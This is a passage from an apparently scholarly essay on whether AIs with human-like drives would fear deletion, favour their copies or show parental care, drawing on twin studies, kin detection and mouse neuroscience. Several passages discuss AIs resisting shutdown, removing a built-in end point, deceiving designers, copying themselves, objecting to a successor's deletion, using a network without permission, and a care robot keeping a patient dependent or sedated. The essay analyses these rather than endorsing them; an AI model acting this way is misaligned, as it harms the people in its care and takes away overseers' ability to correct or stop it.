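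On the opposing view, the original Shriya is dead and the restored Shriya is someone else. Schwitzgebel offers an argument for this that the restored Shriya might use if the police arrested her for a crime the original committed in July. Suppose technicians had installed the March backup in a second body straight away. There would then have been two Shriyas with separate lives, and nobody would blame the second for what the first did in July. The technicians instead waited until August, but that delay can hardly make the restored Shriya the same person as the one who committed the crime.

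This is a good argument that the restored Shriya isn't the woman who jumped, but it doesn't refute Parfit, who accepts that a replica can be a different person and denies that the difference matters. Someone who thinks identity does matter will conclude that Shriya had as much to fear as anyone, even with a backup from that morning.

Moore and Gottlieb suggest another reply to Parfit. Identity may not survive every science-fiction case, but it could still be a biological fact that holds in situations people actually face, and a theory of what it is rational to care about may need nothing more. They also quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that minds are patterns of activity but much less portable than people suppose, because they depend on a particular physical and biological basis. This is a reason to doubt that an emulation could continue a person's life at all. The appeal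 to realistic situations is weaker for an AI that has always been software, since it could realistically be copied.

One of Schwitzgebel's readers would punish the restored Shriya for crimes committed before the restoration. Otherwise, if she didn't mind being replaced, she could commit a crime and then escape punishment by switching to an innocent backup. This loophole would appeal only to someone who doesn't fear deletion, so lawmakers might need to know whether AIs have that fear, even if philosophers never agree on whether they should.

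### Making AI mortal on purpose

A designer could also give an AI a permanent end, which software otherwise lacks. Gibson (2024), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, considers an instruction in an AI's core code that would irreversibly shut it down, perhaps on a set date or after a certain number of operations. He limits the question to new artificial minds, not emulations, that matter morally as much as people do.

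Gibson's most compelling reason for giving AIs a built-in end is that an ageless AI could rule indefinitely. Death has ended the power of some of history's worst rulers, and a built-in end might do the same for an AI after every other safeguard had failed. Ageless AIs would also have a permanent claim on people for energy and repairs, and a growing population of them would need ever more electricity and cobalt. Gibson also discusses whether an endless life would lose its urgency, but doubts that an AI would need a deadline to get things done.

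He still rejects the idea of designers setting an end to an AI's life. He compares it to altering an embryo so that the person lives 40 years instead of 80, and considers it worse because the AI would not otherwise have to die of old age. If an AI found a long life unbearable, it could choose to end it, so designers wouldn't have to impose an end in advance. Giving some AIs an end point and not others would be unjust and might cause resentment. The safeguard also might not work, because an AI could remove the instruction, copy itself or design ageless successors.

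The practical objection may be more serious than Gibson suggests. An AI with a long-term goal would want to remove the instruction, so a measure meant to limit its power could give it a new reason to deceive its designers. Making the clock undetectable, which Gibson mentions, might avoid this, but an AI that doesn't know about its end can't fear it or hurry because of it.

Inman Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, gives a reason to doubt that an end point would create any motive. He argues that AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools for people to use, which have no motivations of their own. He thinks people who worry about robots taking over should blame the users, because "the robots could not care less". However, Omohundro's chess robot doesn't care about being alive either, and it still has a reason to stop people from unplugging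 it.

Mortality might matter more to a system that had to maintain itself as an animal does. A workshop on mortal agents at ALIFE 2025, a conference on artificial life, drew on earlier work on artificial systems that keep their internal conditions within safe limits. Some researchers hope that a machine that can be harmed would take better care of people, who can be harmed too. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a paper from the workshop, treats engineered death and forgetting as ethical choices because they affect an AI's moral status as well as its behaviour. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini gives a reason not to build such systems. He thinks the more immediate danger from AI is agency like that of living organisms, which gather energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and that such agency could be dangerous even without high intelligence.

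The hardware could also make an AI mortal. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for learning that exploits the quirks of one physical device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) explains that what the device learns works only on that device and is lost with it. *Mortal Computation* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary software, which runs on any suitable machine. An operator might still be able to pause or retrain such an AI but couldn't restore it from a backup, so its position would be much closer to a person's.

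### How to find out whether the fear transfers

*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test for whether an AI's end is like a human one. An end fails the test if someone outside the system can undo or avoid it, for instance by restoring a save or copying the program elsewhere. Gibson's end point would usually fail, because a designer could switch it off, but mortal computation might pass.

Liu also ran an experiment with simple learning programs. They observed other programs dying and leaving records that helped the survivors, then chose whether to make a sacrifice to provide for a successor. Programs that could continue as copies and programs that faced irreversible loss learned equally well what death involves. But the programs facing loss made the sacrifice about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the copyable ones. The difference remained after Liu disguised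 the task to remove any cue of death.

Liu concludes that a machine can learn the idea of death from others, but that the idea will motivate it only if it can't escape its own end. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A program that learns from rewards has little reason to give anything up to prevent a loss it won't suffer, so an instrumental goal could explain the result without any fear. The weak link between religion and fear of death suggests that a mind with human drives might respond differently.

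Testing a language model raises a different problem, because the model may recognise a situation from human writing. Liu had a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the other. When the game had a known length, the model betrayed its partner much more often near the end. The effect disappeared when Liu removed the game's name and gave the moves neutral labels, though there were only three repetitions. A test of fear should therefore describe deletion without using words like "death".

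Researchers could tell an emulation that they will delete it and restore it from a backup made a minute, a month or five years earlier. If it fears losing memories and character, its distress should grow with the age of the backup. If it thinks any restored copy is someone else, even a minute-old backup should do little to reassure it. If it cares only about its work, its distress should depend on how much work it would lose, and disappear if somebody else could do the work equally well. To tell whether restoration changes an emulation's fear, researchers would have to follow the same emulations through many restorations, because a population might be calm only because employers had selected calm emulations.

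That would show whether an adult's fear adapts to software, but not where the fear came from. To find that out, researchers would have to raise brain-like AIs with human-like drives and no human stories about death. Some would grow up where operators always restore deleted programs from fresh backups, and others where deletion is permanent. If Cannell is right, only the AIs that face permanent deletion should learn to fear it. If all the AIs feared deletion equally, the fear would probably be innate. If none feared deletion, but all panicked at a simulated rise in carbon dioxide, much of what people feel about death may come from what others have told them.

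## Whether kin altruism would extend to copies

An AI might mind its own deletion less if it loved the copies that survived it. Many animals help their relatives, and no relative could be closer than an exact copy. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that a copied AI with human-like drives would be devoted to its copies.

### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when evolution should lead animals to help their relatives. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* gives his rule as r > c/b, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping and b is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that two animals share a given gene because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. The rule can also be written rb > c, which means that natural selection favours helping when the relative's gain, multiplied by relatedness,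 is greater than the helper's loss.

Suppose a bird can give away food that would have let it raise one more chick. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so selection favours feeding a cousin only if the cousin can then raise more than eight extra chicks. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a sibling would have to raise more than two. An exact copy has a relatedness of 1, so it would have to raise more than one.

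High relatedness can remove the conflict from a prisoner's dilemma, as *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* explains. Suppose each of two animals can give up two offspring so that the other gains three. If both help, each gains one offspring overall, but each would have more offspring by refusing, whatever the other does. Hamilton's rule also counts the partner's gain, multiplied by relatedness, r, so the net effect of helping is 3r − 2. This is −1/2 for full siblings (r = 1/2), so selection still favours refusing, but it is +1 for copies (r = 1), so selection favours helping whatever the partner does.

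### Why the rule doesn't predict love

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread over many generations, not a calculation that any brain performs. Selection can favour help for relatives only if the animal has some cue for recognising them, and a cue that worked for cousins and brothers may fail completely for a copy.

Human ancestors also rarely met anything like a copy of themselves. Roughly one pregnancy in 250 produces identical twins, so a gene that affected only how people treat an identical twin would rarely have mattered. Copying an emulation or a brain-like AI would not by itself make it fond of its copies.

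Copying might not start selection for such fondness either. Biologists measure relatedness against the average for the population, as *Competitive environments* does. If a data centre ran a million copies of one AI and nothing else, every pair would be identical, so no pair would be more alike than average, and selection would have no variants to act on. Selection would need competing lineages that differed in how they treated their own copies. Shulman's self-sacrificing groups could arise that way, but only after many rounds of competition.

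### How people recognise their siblings

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people use two cues to recognise siblings. One is seeing their own mother care for the sibling as a newborn. Only older siblings can have this cue, because younger ones were not yet born at the time. The other is the number of years the two children live together while their parents look after them.

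The researchers asked 154 people aged 16 to 21 how many favours they had done for each of their siblings, 287 in total, in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to each one. They added the two answers to get an altruism score. For the 185 siblings without the newborn cue, the score rose with the number of years together (a correlation of 0.41). For the 102 siblings with the cue, the score was higher on average, and years together made almost no difference (0.05). Judging from the fitted lines, 14 to 18 years of living together seem to produce about as much altruism as the newborn cue alone.

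The pattern was much the same when other participants answered questions about incest. Those who had lived longer with a sibling were more disgusted by the idea of sex with that sibling, but only when the newborn cue was missing. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain keeps a single number for each familiar person, which they call a kinship index, and that a higher index increases both altruism and sexual aversion.

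The number of years participants had lived with a sibling while growing up predicted their altruism towards that sibling, even when they thought the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. Here the cue of growing up together seems to have outweighed the learned concept of kinship.

The evidence is limited because it rests on self-reports, and families who stay together may differ in other ways. The researchers also never asked whether participants remembered their mother with the baby. They assumed this of participants who had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain they had the same mother. However, this combination predicted altruism better than either condition alone. Later work also supports the two cues. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes further tests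 of them in more than one culture, and *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together matters more than genetic relatedness in families with step- and half-siblings.

Byrnes expects psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides to reject his account of the brain, but they partly agree with him on this subject. They argue that the cues must be built in, because a child would have to know who its relatives were before it could learn which signals indicate relatedness. Cannell suggests that the brain uses familiarity as a proxy for kinship. This fits the cue of years spent together, but it doesn't explain why those years stop mattering once someone has seen their own mother with the newborn.

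### Two copies who never shared a home

Anna, the ordinary woman discussed earlier, becomes an emulation and is copied once, producing Beth. Anna was six when her brother was born, and she lived with an older stepsister from age three until she was eighteen. Anna and Beth remember all of this equally well, but they have never lived together.

| Person | Genes shared with Anna by descent | Newborn cue | Childhood years together | Kin feeling the two cues predict |
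|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth, her copy | All | No | 0 | Low |
| Younger brother | Half | Yes | 12 | High |
| Older stepsister | None | No | 15 | High |
| Colleague | None | No | 0 | Low |

Under Hamilton's rule, Anna should put Beth first, but the two cues rank Beth with the colleague and an unrelated stepsister near the brother. Anna and Beth might both be devoted to the brother and feel nothing in particular for each other. If the kinship index works as the researchers think, Anna and Beth would also lack the sexual aversion that siblings normally have.

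Anna remembers Beth's childhood, since it was her own. But those memories contain no second child, so a circuit that counts time spent near somebody else would record no time with Beth. Living together from now on might not help much either, because Lieberman and colleagues think the brain adds up the years in which children receive parental care, and Anna is past that age.

She might still respond to Beth's face and manner. Lieberman and colleagues list resemblance as another possible cue, and Beth resembles Anna more closely than anyone else could. The best human evidence on this comes from twins.

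### Identical twins

Identical twins who grew up in separate homes are the closest human equivalent of Anna and Beth. Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003), in *Meeting one's twin*, studied 44 identical and 33 fraternal pairs who had been separated at an average age of eight months and met again nearly forty years later. The identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other than the fraternal twins did. Twins felt closer to each other than to the adoptive siblings they had grown up with. Those who thought they looked alike felt closer, but the amount of contact since their reunion mostly made no difference.

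The two sibling cues don't easily explain this, because these twins had spent at most a few years of early childhood together. The finding suggests that Anna could warm to Beth quickly. But the twins knew whom they were meeting, and most people expect twins to be close, so it is hard to tell whether the feeling came from an innate response to resemblance or from the learned concept "my twin". The difference matters less for predicting what Anna would feel, because she would also know who Beth was. Closeness is not certain, though. In older studies of identical twins raised apart, 14 of the 54 pairs with clear records did not become close.

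In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs play a prisoner's dilemma game, and the identical twins cooperated more often. Both kinds of twin usually live together from birth, so years together can't explain the difference. But identical twins also look more alike, are treated more similarly and tend to be closer friends, and any of these might explain it.

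Identical twins may also cooperate because they think alike. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared how well pairs of children aged 7 to 13 matched answers without conferring. The 53 identical pairs agreed more than the 85 fraternal pairs and the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. A player who expects her twin to choose whatever she chooses has a reason to cooperate even if she doesn't care about her twin.

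Identical twins do not always cooperate better than fraternal twins. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore a game in which the children pulled an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns winning, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected. When every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs competed much more, fighting over which end of the apparatus each would use. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin is clearly dominant. Two copies of an AI would have even less basis for deciding which one gives way.

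In *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships*, parents reported that identical twins treated each other no better than fraternal twins or ordinary siblings did. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found a difference because they asked about closeness, while this one asked mainly about what the children did. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships* notes that twins tend to have more intense relationships than other siblings, with more support and more conflict.

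Grief is probably a better measure of attachment than a game played for small stakes. *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives* (Segal and Bouchard) surveyed 49 people who had lost an identical twin and 19 who had lost a fraternal one. The identical twins reported more intense grief, and both groups together grieved more for their twin than for their mothers. A larger survey, *Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins' Retrospective and Current Bereavement-related Behaviors* (Segal, Sussman and colleagues, 2002), questioned 325 identical and 176 fraternal twins. It found a difference between identical and fraternal twins only among those recalling the first months after the death, not among those describing their current feelings. About half the participants in this larger survey had attended a support group for bereaved twins, so it may have over-represented people who took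 the loss especially hard.

*Risk of psychiatric disorders among the surviving twins after a co-twin loss* (Song, Larsson and colleagues, 2020) used national records to identify 4,528 Swedish twins whose twin had died, and compared many of them with other siblings who had lost the same person. Surviving identical twins received a first psychiatric diagnosis at 2.45 times the siblings' rate, and surviving fraternal twins at 1.29 times. Fraternal twins are no more closely related than other full siblings, so the extra 29 per cent can't be due to relatedness and probably comes from growing up together at the same age. The higher figure for identical twins is harder to interpret, because whatever made one twin vulnerable to an early death may have made the other vulnerable to mental illness.

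Berg and Drepper (2018), in *A Unique Bond*, used Danish records and a statistical model that separates this kind of shared frailty from the effect of bereavement. They estimate that losing an identical twin at 75 shortens a man's remaining life by more than a year on average, and that losing a fraternal twin has a smaller effect. So genetically identical people can become strongly attached. But most of these twins had known each other all their lives, so the grief studies are better evidence about what Anna and Beth might feel after decades together than about what they would feel on the first day.

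### Aphids, wasps and tumours

Some animals live among genetic copies of themselves, and selection has had millions of years to shape how they treat each other. Many aphids reproduce without sex, so a colony inside a plant gall usually consists of one female's genetically identical descendants. In some species, part of the brood develops into soldiers that attack predators and often die doing so. Soldiers of several species never reproduce. Their sacrifice fits Hamilton's rule, since the sisters they save carry all the same genes.

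Aphids' altruism depends on where they are. In one North American species that forms galls on cottonwood trees, aphids often wander into galls that belong to other clones. There they do less of the fighting and develop faster into breeders. An aphid doesn't need any concept of a sister to do this, as long as something about the foreign gall changes its behaviour.

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays one or two eggs inside a moth's egg. Each wasp egg divides into a clone of a thousand or more larvae, which eat the moth's caterpillar from inside. Some larvae become soldiers, which kill competitors and die without reproducing. If a male and a female clone share a caterpillar, the female soldiers kill many of their brothers, which leaves more food for their identical sisters. The soldiers seem to recognise members of their own clone by a membrane around each larva. Even in an animal that evolved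 to live among copies, altruism towards them relies on a cue, and two programs in different data centres might have nothing like that membrane.

Cancer shows that cooperation within a clone can fail. Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, and most of them work and die without passing their genes to the next generation. But a small mutation can be enough to make one cell divide when it shouldn't. Its descendants start with almost exactly the same genes as the surrounding cells, but they multiply at those cells' expense and usually die with the body they have damaged.

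Bodies limit the damage from cancer partly by killing abnormal cells and partly by starting each generation from a single cell, so a tumour's mutations are not normally passed on to the patient's children. An operator can get much the same protection by starting every copy from one trusted save. But saving whichever copy performed best last month also preserves whatever else changed in it, possibly including a tendency to take computing time from the others.

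### When identical goals conflict

Copies can become rivals without any mutation, as Shulman's selfish B and C did. A goal such as "that I be the one who succeeds" refers to whoever holds it, so Anna and Beth would each want to be the one who succeeds. Two copies that share a goal such as "that the theorem be proved" want the same outcome, because that goal doesn't refer to its holder.

Suppose both women are trying to prove a theorem and can either share their notes or keep them private. The table gives made-up chances that each will prove it first.

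| Who shares notes | Anna proves it first | Beth proves it first | Somebody proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Only Anna | 25% | 55% | 80% |
| Both | 45% | 45% | 90% |

If Anna only wants the theorem proved, she should share her notes whether or not Beth shares hers. If she wants to prove it herself, she does better by keeping them private, because sharing lowers her chance from 30 to 25 per cent when Beth doesn't share and from 55 to 45 per cent when Beth does. But if Anna also values Beth's success at more than half of her own, she should share in both cases. If she valued it as much as her own, as Hamilton's rule implies for a copy, there would be no conflict between them, but the sibling cues give little reason to expect that she would.

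Many human drives have this form. Under Byrnes's Approval Reward, for example, two copies with the same friends would compete for those friends' admiration. Their shared past could make the competition worse. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes on a world of human clones, points out that identical twins often choose quite different partners. But Anna and Beth both remember marrying the same man, buying the same house and writing the same unfinished novel.

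Learning from reward could also reduce any initial generosity. If Anna gives Beth an afternoon of her own computing time, Anna experiences the loss and Beth experiences the gain. If Anna's brain learns from its own rewards, she will gradually give less unless Beth's pleasure is itself rewarding to her. Sympathy Reward could make it rewarding, but that drive applies to friends in general, whether or not they are copies.

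Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat the question as a practical legal problem in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a household AI that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the AIs involved had used a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the household had employed one agent or eighteen. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think a cluster of copies might have identical goals, competing goals, or a mixture of both.

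One proposal is for a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. An AI manager would lose money and computing power if it gave control to an AI with different goals, so its proponents expect managers to audit their subordinates and test any new ones they create. These tests would be unnecessary if an AI could always trust its copies.

They also argue that a punishment which falls on the wrong AI won't deter the guilty one. That is true only if AIs are indifferent to one another. If copies loved each other as siblings do, an AI might obey the law to protect a copy from punishment, and a court could deter a whole lineage by threatening any member. That could be unfair, since the threatened copy might have done nothing wrong.

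### How copies grow apart

Identical twins have a relatedness of 1 all their lives, however different they become. The relatedness of two copies, Anna and Beth, is not fixed in this way, because selection depends on what the next generation inherits, and the operator decides that. If the operator always makes new copies from the original save, nothing that Anna and Beth learn separately is passed on. If the operator copies Anna and Beth as they are now, every difference between them is inherited, and two competing lineages can develop.

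Divergence also changes what copies have reason to do. In the minute after the split, Anna and Beth will probably answer any question the same way. In the theorem example, both will share their notes or neither will, so each can expect a 45 per cent chance if she decides to share and 30 per cent if she doesn't. Even a selfish copy might therefore share. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good reason to share, because Anna's decision doesn't cause Beth's. In any case, the reason weakens as Anna and Beth learn different things and become less able to predict each other.

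Copies that work together might grow fond of each other, as colleagues do, even as they become less similar. Copies that work apart would also become less similar, but without gaining that affection. After five years in separate jobs, they might have little more reason to help each other than two people who went to the same school. Hanson's clans might therefore have to work constantly to keep their members loyal to each other.

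Merging could reverse the process. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons that can divide and combine at will, threaten ethical systems based on individual rights, because those systems require stable, countable persons. They would also blur the difference between altruism and prudence. If Anna gave Beth an afternoon of computing time and the two merged that night, keeping both sets of memories, the merged person would remember both losing the time and enjoying it. Anna could then be generous to Beth for the same reason that people save for their old age.

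### Whom else the drive might pick out

An AI might feel kinship with someone other than its copies. Suppose designers gave a brain-like AI both human sibling cues, with its main trainer in place of a mother. If the AI watched that trainer teach a newly built AI, even one designed by another company, it might class the newcomer as a younger sibling. A copy of the first AI started in another building would provide no such cue.

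If the AI identified kin by time spent together, it might favour a user over a copy of itself. Someone who talked to it for three hours every evening throughout its training would have spent far more time with it than a copy it had never met. Developers who spent enough time with it might also count as kin, as might other models that worked alongside it. If the AI trained mostly alone on recorded data, it might treat nobody as kin.

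A language model would probably have to rely on the concept of family it learned from text, where people have applied it to monks, soldiers, trade unionists and the whole human race. A model could apply it to its copies, to other models from the same developer, or to the people who wrote its training text. GLM-5.3 appeared to care about its successors' character, but this needn't involve family feeling, since the model seemed to be protecting goals.

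### How to test for it

A prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether copies care about each other, since they may cooperate only because they expect to make the same choice. A better test would let only one copy decide. An experimenter could offer Anna ten hours of computing time and let her give any of it to her copy, Beth, who could not respond and would never learn who sent it. Anna would therefore gain nothing by giving. Researchers would need to repeat this with many people not selected for their attitude to copies, and compare what they gave to a copy, a brother, a friend and a stranger.

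To find the cue, researchers could vary what the giver knows and perceives. Anna might deal with Beth through plain text without knowing who she was, or meet a stranger who had been given Beth's face and voice. If Anna is generous to the stranger, she is responding to resemblance. If she is generous to anyone the experimenter calls her copy, whether or not it is true, she is responding to the learned concept of a copy. If only years of shared life make her more generous, the sibling cues found in people carry over to software.

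Researchers could run a version of this with language models now. A model would divide limited computing time between its own task and the same task done by an identical copy, a copy with a different history, another company's model or a human user. The experimenter would sometimes mislabel the recipients, and would state the goal either as getting the task done or as being the one who does it. A model that favours copies only when they are labelled as copies is applying the concept of a copy. A model that shares freely when the goal is to get the task done, but keeps everything when the goal is to do the task itself, is behaving as Hamilton's rule would predict for strangers.

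## What parental care would attach to

An AI that felt nothing for its copies might still care for something weaker than itself, as parents do. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build that drive into AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports Hinton's reasoning. Like Omohundro, Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and get more control, so he thinks people who try to dominate such a system will fail. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore told his audience, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

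Hinton explained how the control works in an interview that December, reported in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025). He said mothers have evolved strong responses to their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones change, and she gets rewards for being nice to it. Hinton argued that an AI built this way would keep its care even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop being annoyed by crying because that would be bad for the baby. He added that he had held this view for only a few months and hadn't read all the literature.

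Hinton made the same proposal at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, as Magdaleno (2026) reported in *KI als Mutter*. But "controlled" overstates a baby's influence over its mother. A baby can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has an injection.

### How a mouse comes to care for pups

In mice, parental care depends heavily on a small group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. These neurons produce a molecule called galanin, and Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported in 2014 that they become active when either sex looks after pups. Destroying them made both males and females much worse parents. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated the neurons with light, the males groomed the pups instead.

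In 2018 the same laboratory found that the galanin neurons form separate pools with different functions. One pool promotes grooming. Another connects to the brain's reward system and makes a mouse more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. A third reduces the mouse's interest in other adults. An engineer could therefore copy the motivation to be near an infant without copying the behaviour that helps the infant.

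Jonny Kohl's group at the Francis Crick Institute showed in 2023 that oestrogen and progesterone act on these galanin neurons during pregnancy and leave them responding more strongly and selectively to pups. But pregnancy isn't essential for parental care. Virgin female rats avoid pups at first, yet most begin to care for them after about a week of constant exposure.

All of this happens in what Byrnes calls the steering part of the brain, and the circuits respond to cues such as smells and cries. People have a medial preoptic area too, but nobody can ethically repeat these experiments on them, so the evidence about human parents is less direct. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby. Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by digitally exaggerating or reducing these features in photographs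 of infants. Adults rated the exaggerated faces as cuter and felt more inclined to care for the babies.

### Adopted children, cats and cuckoos

A mother mouse will usually raise another female's pups if a technician puts them in her nest early enough. Ewes are more selective, because a ewe learns her own lamb's smell soon after birth and then butts strange lambs away. To get a ewe whose lamb has died to accept an orphan, shepherds have long dressed the orphan in the dead lamb's skin. Even this selective care depends on a cue that someone else can supply.

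People can be devoted to children they know are not their genetic offspring. In a 2007 study of American families with a child in first grade, Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found that couples who had adopted invested at least as much time and money in the child as genetic parents did. Adoptive parents are not typical adults, because they have usually waited years for a child and passed an agency's checks. Stepparents, by contrast, often get a child as part of a relationship with somebody else. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that stepparents in Canada killed young children at many times the rate of genetic parents, though a later Swedish study did not find the same excess. Neither adopters nor stepparents share the child's genes by descent, so much of the difference between them must come from something else, probably how much they wanted a child.

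Care also extends to other species. In a small 2014 brain-imaging study, Luke Stoeckel and colleagues showed 14 mothers pictures of their own child and their own dog, and found overlapping responses in areas involved in emotion and reward. A midbrain area important for reward responded only to the child. Cats may prompt care more directly. Karen McComb and colleagues reported in 2009 that some cats that want food add a high-pitched cry to their purr, at a frequency close to a crying baby's, and that people find this purr more urgent even if they have never owned a cat.

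The common cuckoo exploits the cues that prompt parents to feed their young. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest throws out the warbler's own eggs or young, then begs so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies showed in 1999 that the warblers feed this unrelated chick about as much as they would feed four of their own.

### When parents withhold care

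Infants don't always get the care they cry for. In the 1970s the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy documented that male langur monkeys in India sometimes take over a troop and kill infants that other males fathered. In *Mother Nature* (1999) she argued that mothers' care is conditional too. A woman with little food, no help and older children to feed might have more children survive if she gave up a newborn. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, mothers left large numbers of babies at foundling homes, where a large share of them died. Families that kept all their children often had favourites, and in many places they gave sons more food or medical care than daughters.

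Hrdy points out in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that mothers in other ape species almost never abandon a baby, even a badly disabled one. She thinks human mothers are more selective because they evolved to rely on fathers, grandmothers and other helpers, so their commitment depends partly on the support they expect. Visible disability is one of the most common reasons that parents in past societies gave for abandoning or killing a newborn. Many mothers, but not all, fit Hinton's reassurance in the TMTPost interview that the mother of a disabled child still wants it to do the best it can, even if it will never be as clever as she is.

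At least in mice, neglect has its own circuitry. In 2021 Dulac's laboratory described a group of neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus that become active when mice attack pups. Stimulating their connections made mice neglect, avoid or attack pups. A designer could presumably leave this system out. The danger in the cry itself would be harder to remove, because a parent who can't bear the sound has a reason to stop it by any means. Ronald Barr and colleagues found in 2006 that hospital admissions of shaken babies rise and fall with age much as normal crying does, but peak a few weeks later. A less violent method was Godfrey's Cordial, a syrup containing opium that British families gave babies for generations to keep them quiet.

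### What an AI might take for its child

Suppose the designers of a brain-like AI copy the mouse's system for parental care but use human cues. The AI gets reward for attending to whatever looks small and round-faced, sounds distressed and can't manage by itself. The designers want it to care for people, but most of the people it deals with will be adults typing to it, who won't provide most of these cues.

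| Possible child | Infant cues it would give | Does it carry on the AI's design? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult user | Few, unless the person is ill or upset | No |
| A new copy | None, since it is fully capable from the start | Completely |
| A successor model in training | Clumsiness, constant mistakes and steady improvement | In part |
| A long project | A need for attention, but no face or voice | No |
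| A program built to look and sound helpless | As many as its maker likes | No |

If shared code counts as shared genes, a copy fits the function of parental care best. But a copy never has an infancy, so it would seem to the original more like a colleague with the same knowledge than a baby.

A successor model is a better fit for parental care. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so one model may spend months marking another's work, correcting its errors and watching it improve. This is much more like raising a child than answering a stranger's questions is. GLM-5.3 apparently wasn't fond of its successor, but an AI that was might object if its developers wanted to delete or retrain the successor, much as a parent would object to social workers taking a child away.

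A language model would attach parental care to a project through a learned concept, since it has read thousands of novelists and engineers calling their work their baby. It has also read about devoted mothers, smothering mothers and Medea, who killed her children, so telling it to act as a mother would leave open which kind it should imitate. An emulation made by scanning a mother's brain wouldn't have this problem, because it would want her own child.

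The last candidate in the table is the cuckoo. A company that sold virtual pets could give them larger eyes and more piercing cries than any human baby has, making them far stronger rivals for an AI's care than Byrnes's teddy bears. Mother rats will likewise keep taking in pups that an experimenter supplies. William Wilsoncroft reported in 1969 that they would press a lever to have a pup delivered, carry it to the nest and go back for another. One did so hundreds of times in three hours, with nothing in her drive to make her stop once she had enough pups.

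### Children who never grow up

Even an AI that chose the right people to care for could harm them if its reward depended on their cues of distress. For example, a care robot might get 5 units of reward each time it relieves someone's distress. Suppose it looks after a woman recovering from a stroke, who needs help ten times a day. If the robot does everything for her, it gets 50 units a day for as long as she lives. If it teaches her to dress and cook again, she will need help only twice a day and it will get 10. The robot would learn to keep doing everything for her, even if it wished her no harm.

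The designers could instead make each bout of distress lower the robot's reward by 5 units and its relief restore them. The robot would then gain nothing from her helplessness, but it would have no reason to teach her either. If relief restored nothing, the robot would have a reason to reduce calls for help, which it could do by teaching her, sedating her or disconnecting the microphone.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the more general worry that powerful AI systems might "spoil" people through a distorted form of caregiving that leaves them passive. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that AI researchers should learn from the parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers who raise children. Much of what these people do is make themselves less necessary, for example by teaching children to tie their own shoelaces instead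 of continuing to do it for them.

Mammal parents reduce their care as their young grow, partly because infant cues fade. Babies cry less as they get older, their faces lengthen, and they start to push their parents away. The parental drive also changes. Joan Morrell's group at Rutgers University found that eight days after giving birth, most rat mothers preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine. By day sixteen, when the pups were nearly old enough to wean, most preferred the cocaine chamber.

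In Hinton's picture, people stay permanently less capable than the AI, so they would never outgrow its care. If designers also copied the way parental care fades, the result might be worse. An AI whose devotion ended after eighteen years of its own experience would lose interest in humanity in a little over nine weeks if it ran at a hundred times human speed.

Hinton comes closest to answering this in his remark about disabled children. A mother who wants her child to do the best it can will teach it whatever it is able to learn. That mother is concerned with how her child's life goes, but the features Hinton lists as making mothers care are cries, hormones and rewards. Human parents usually have both the concern and these features. An engineer would have to build the concern, and could easily end up with only the features.

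### Guardrails, chemistry and the missing instructions

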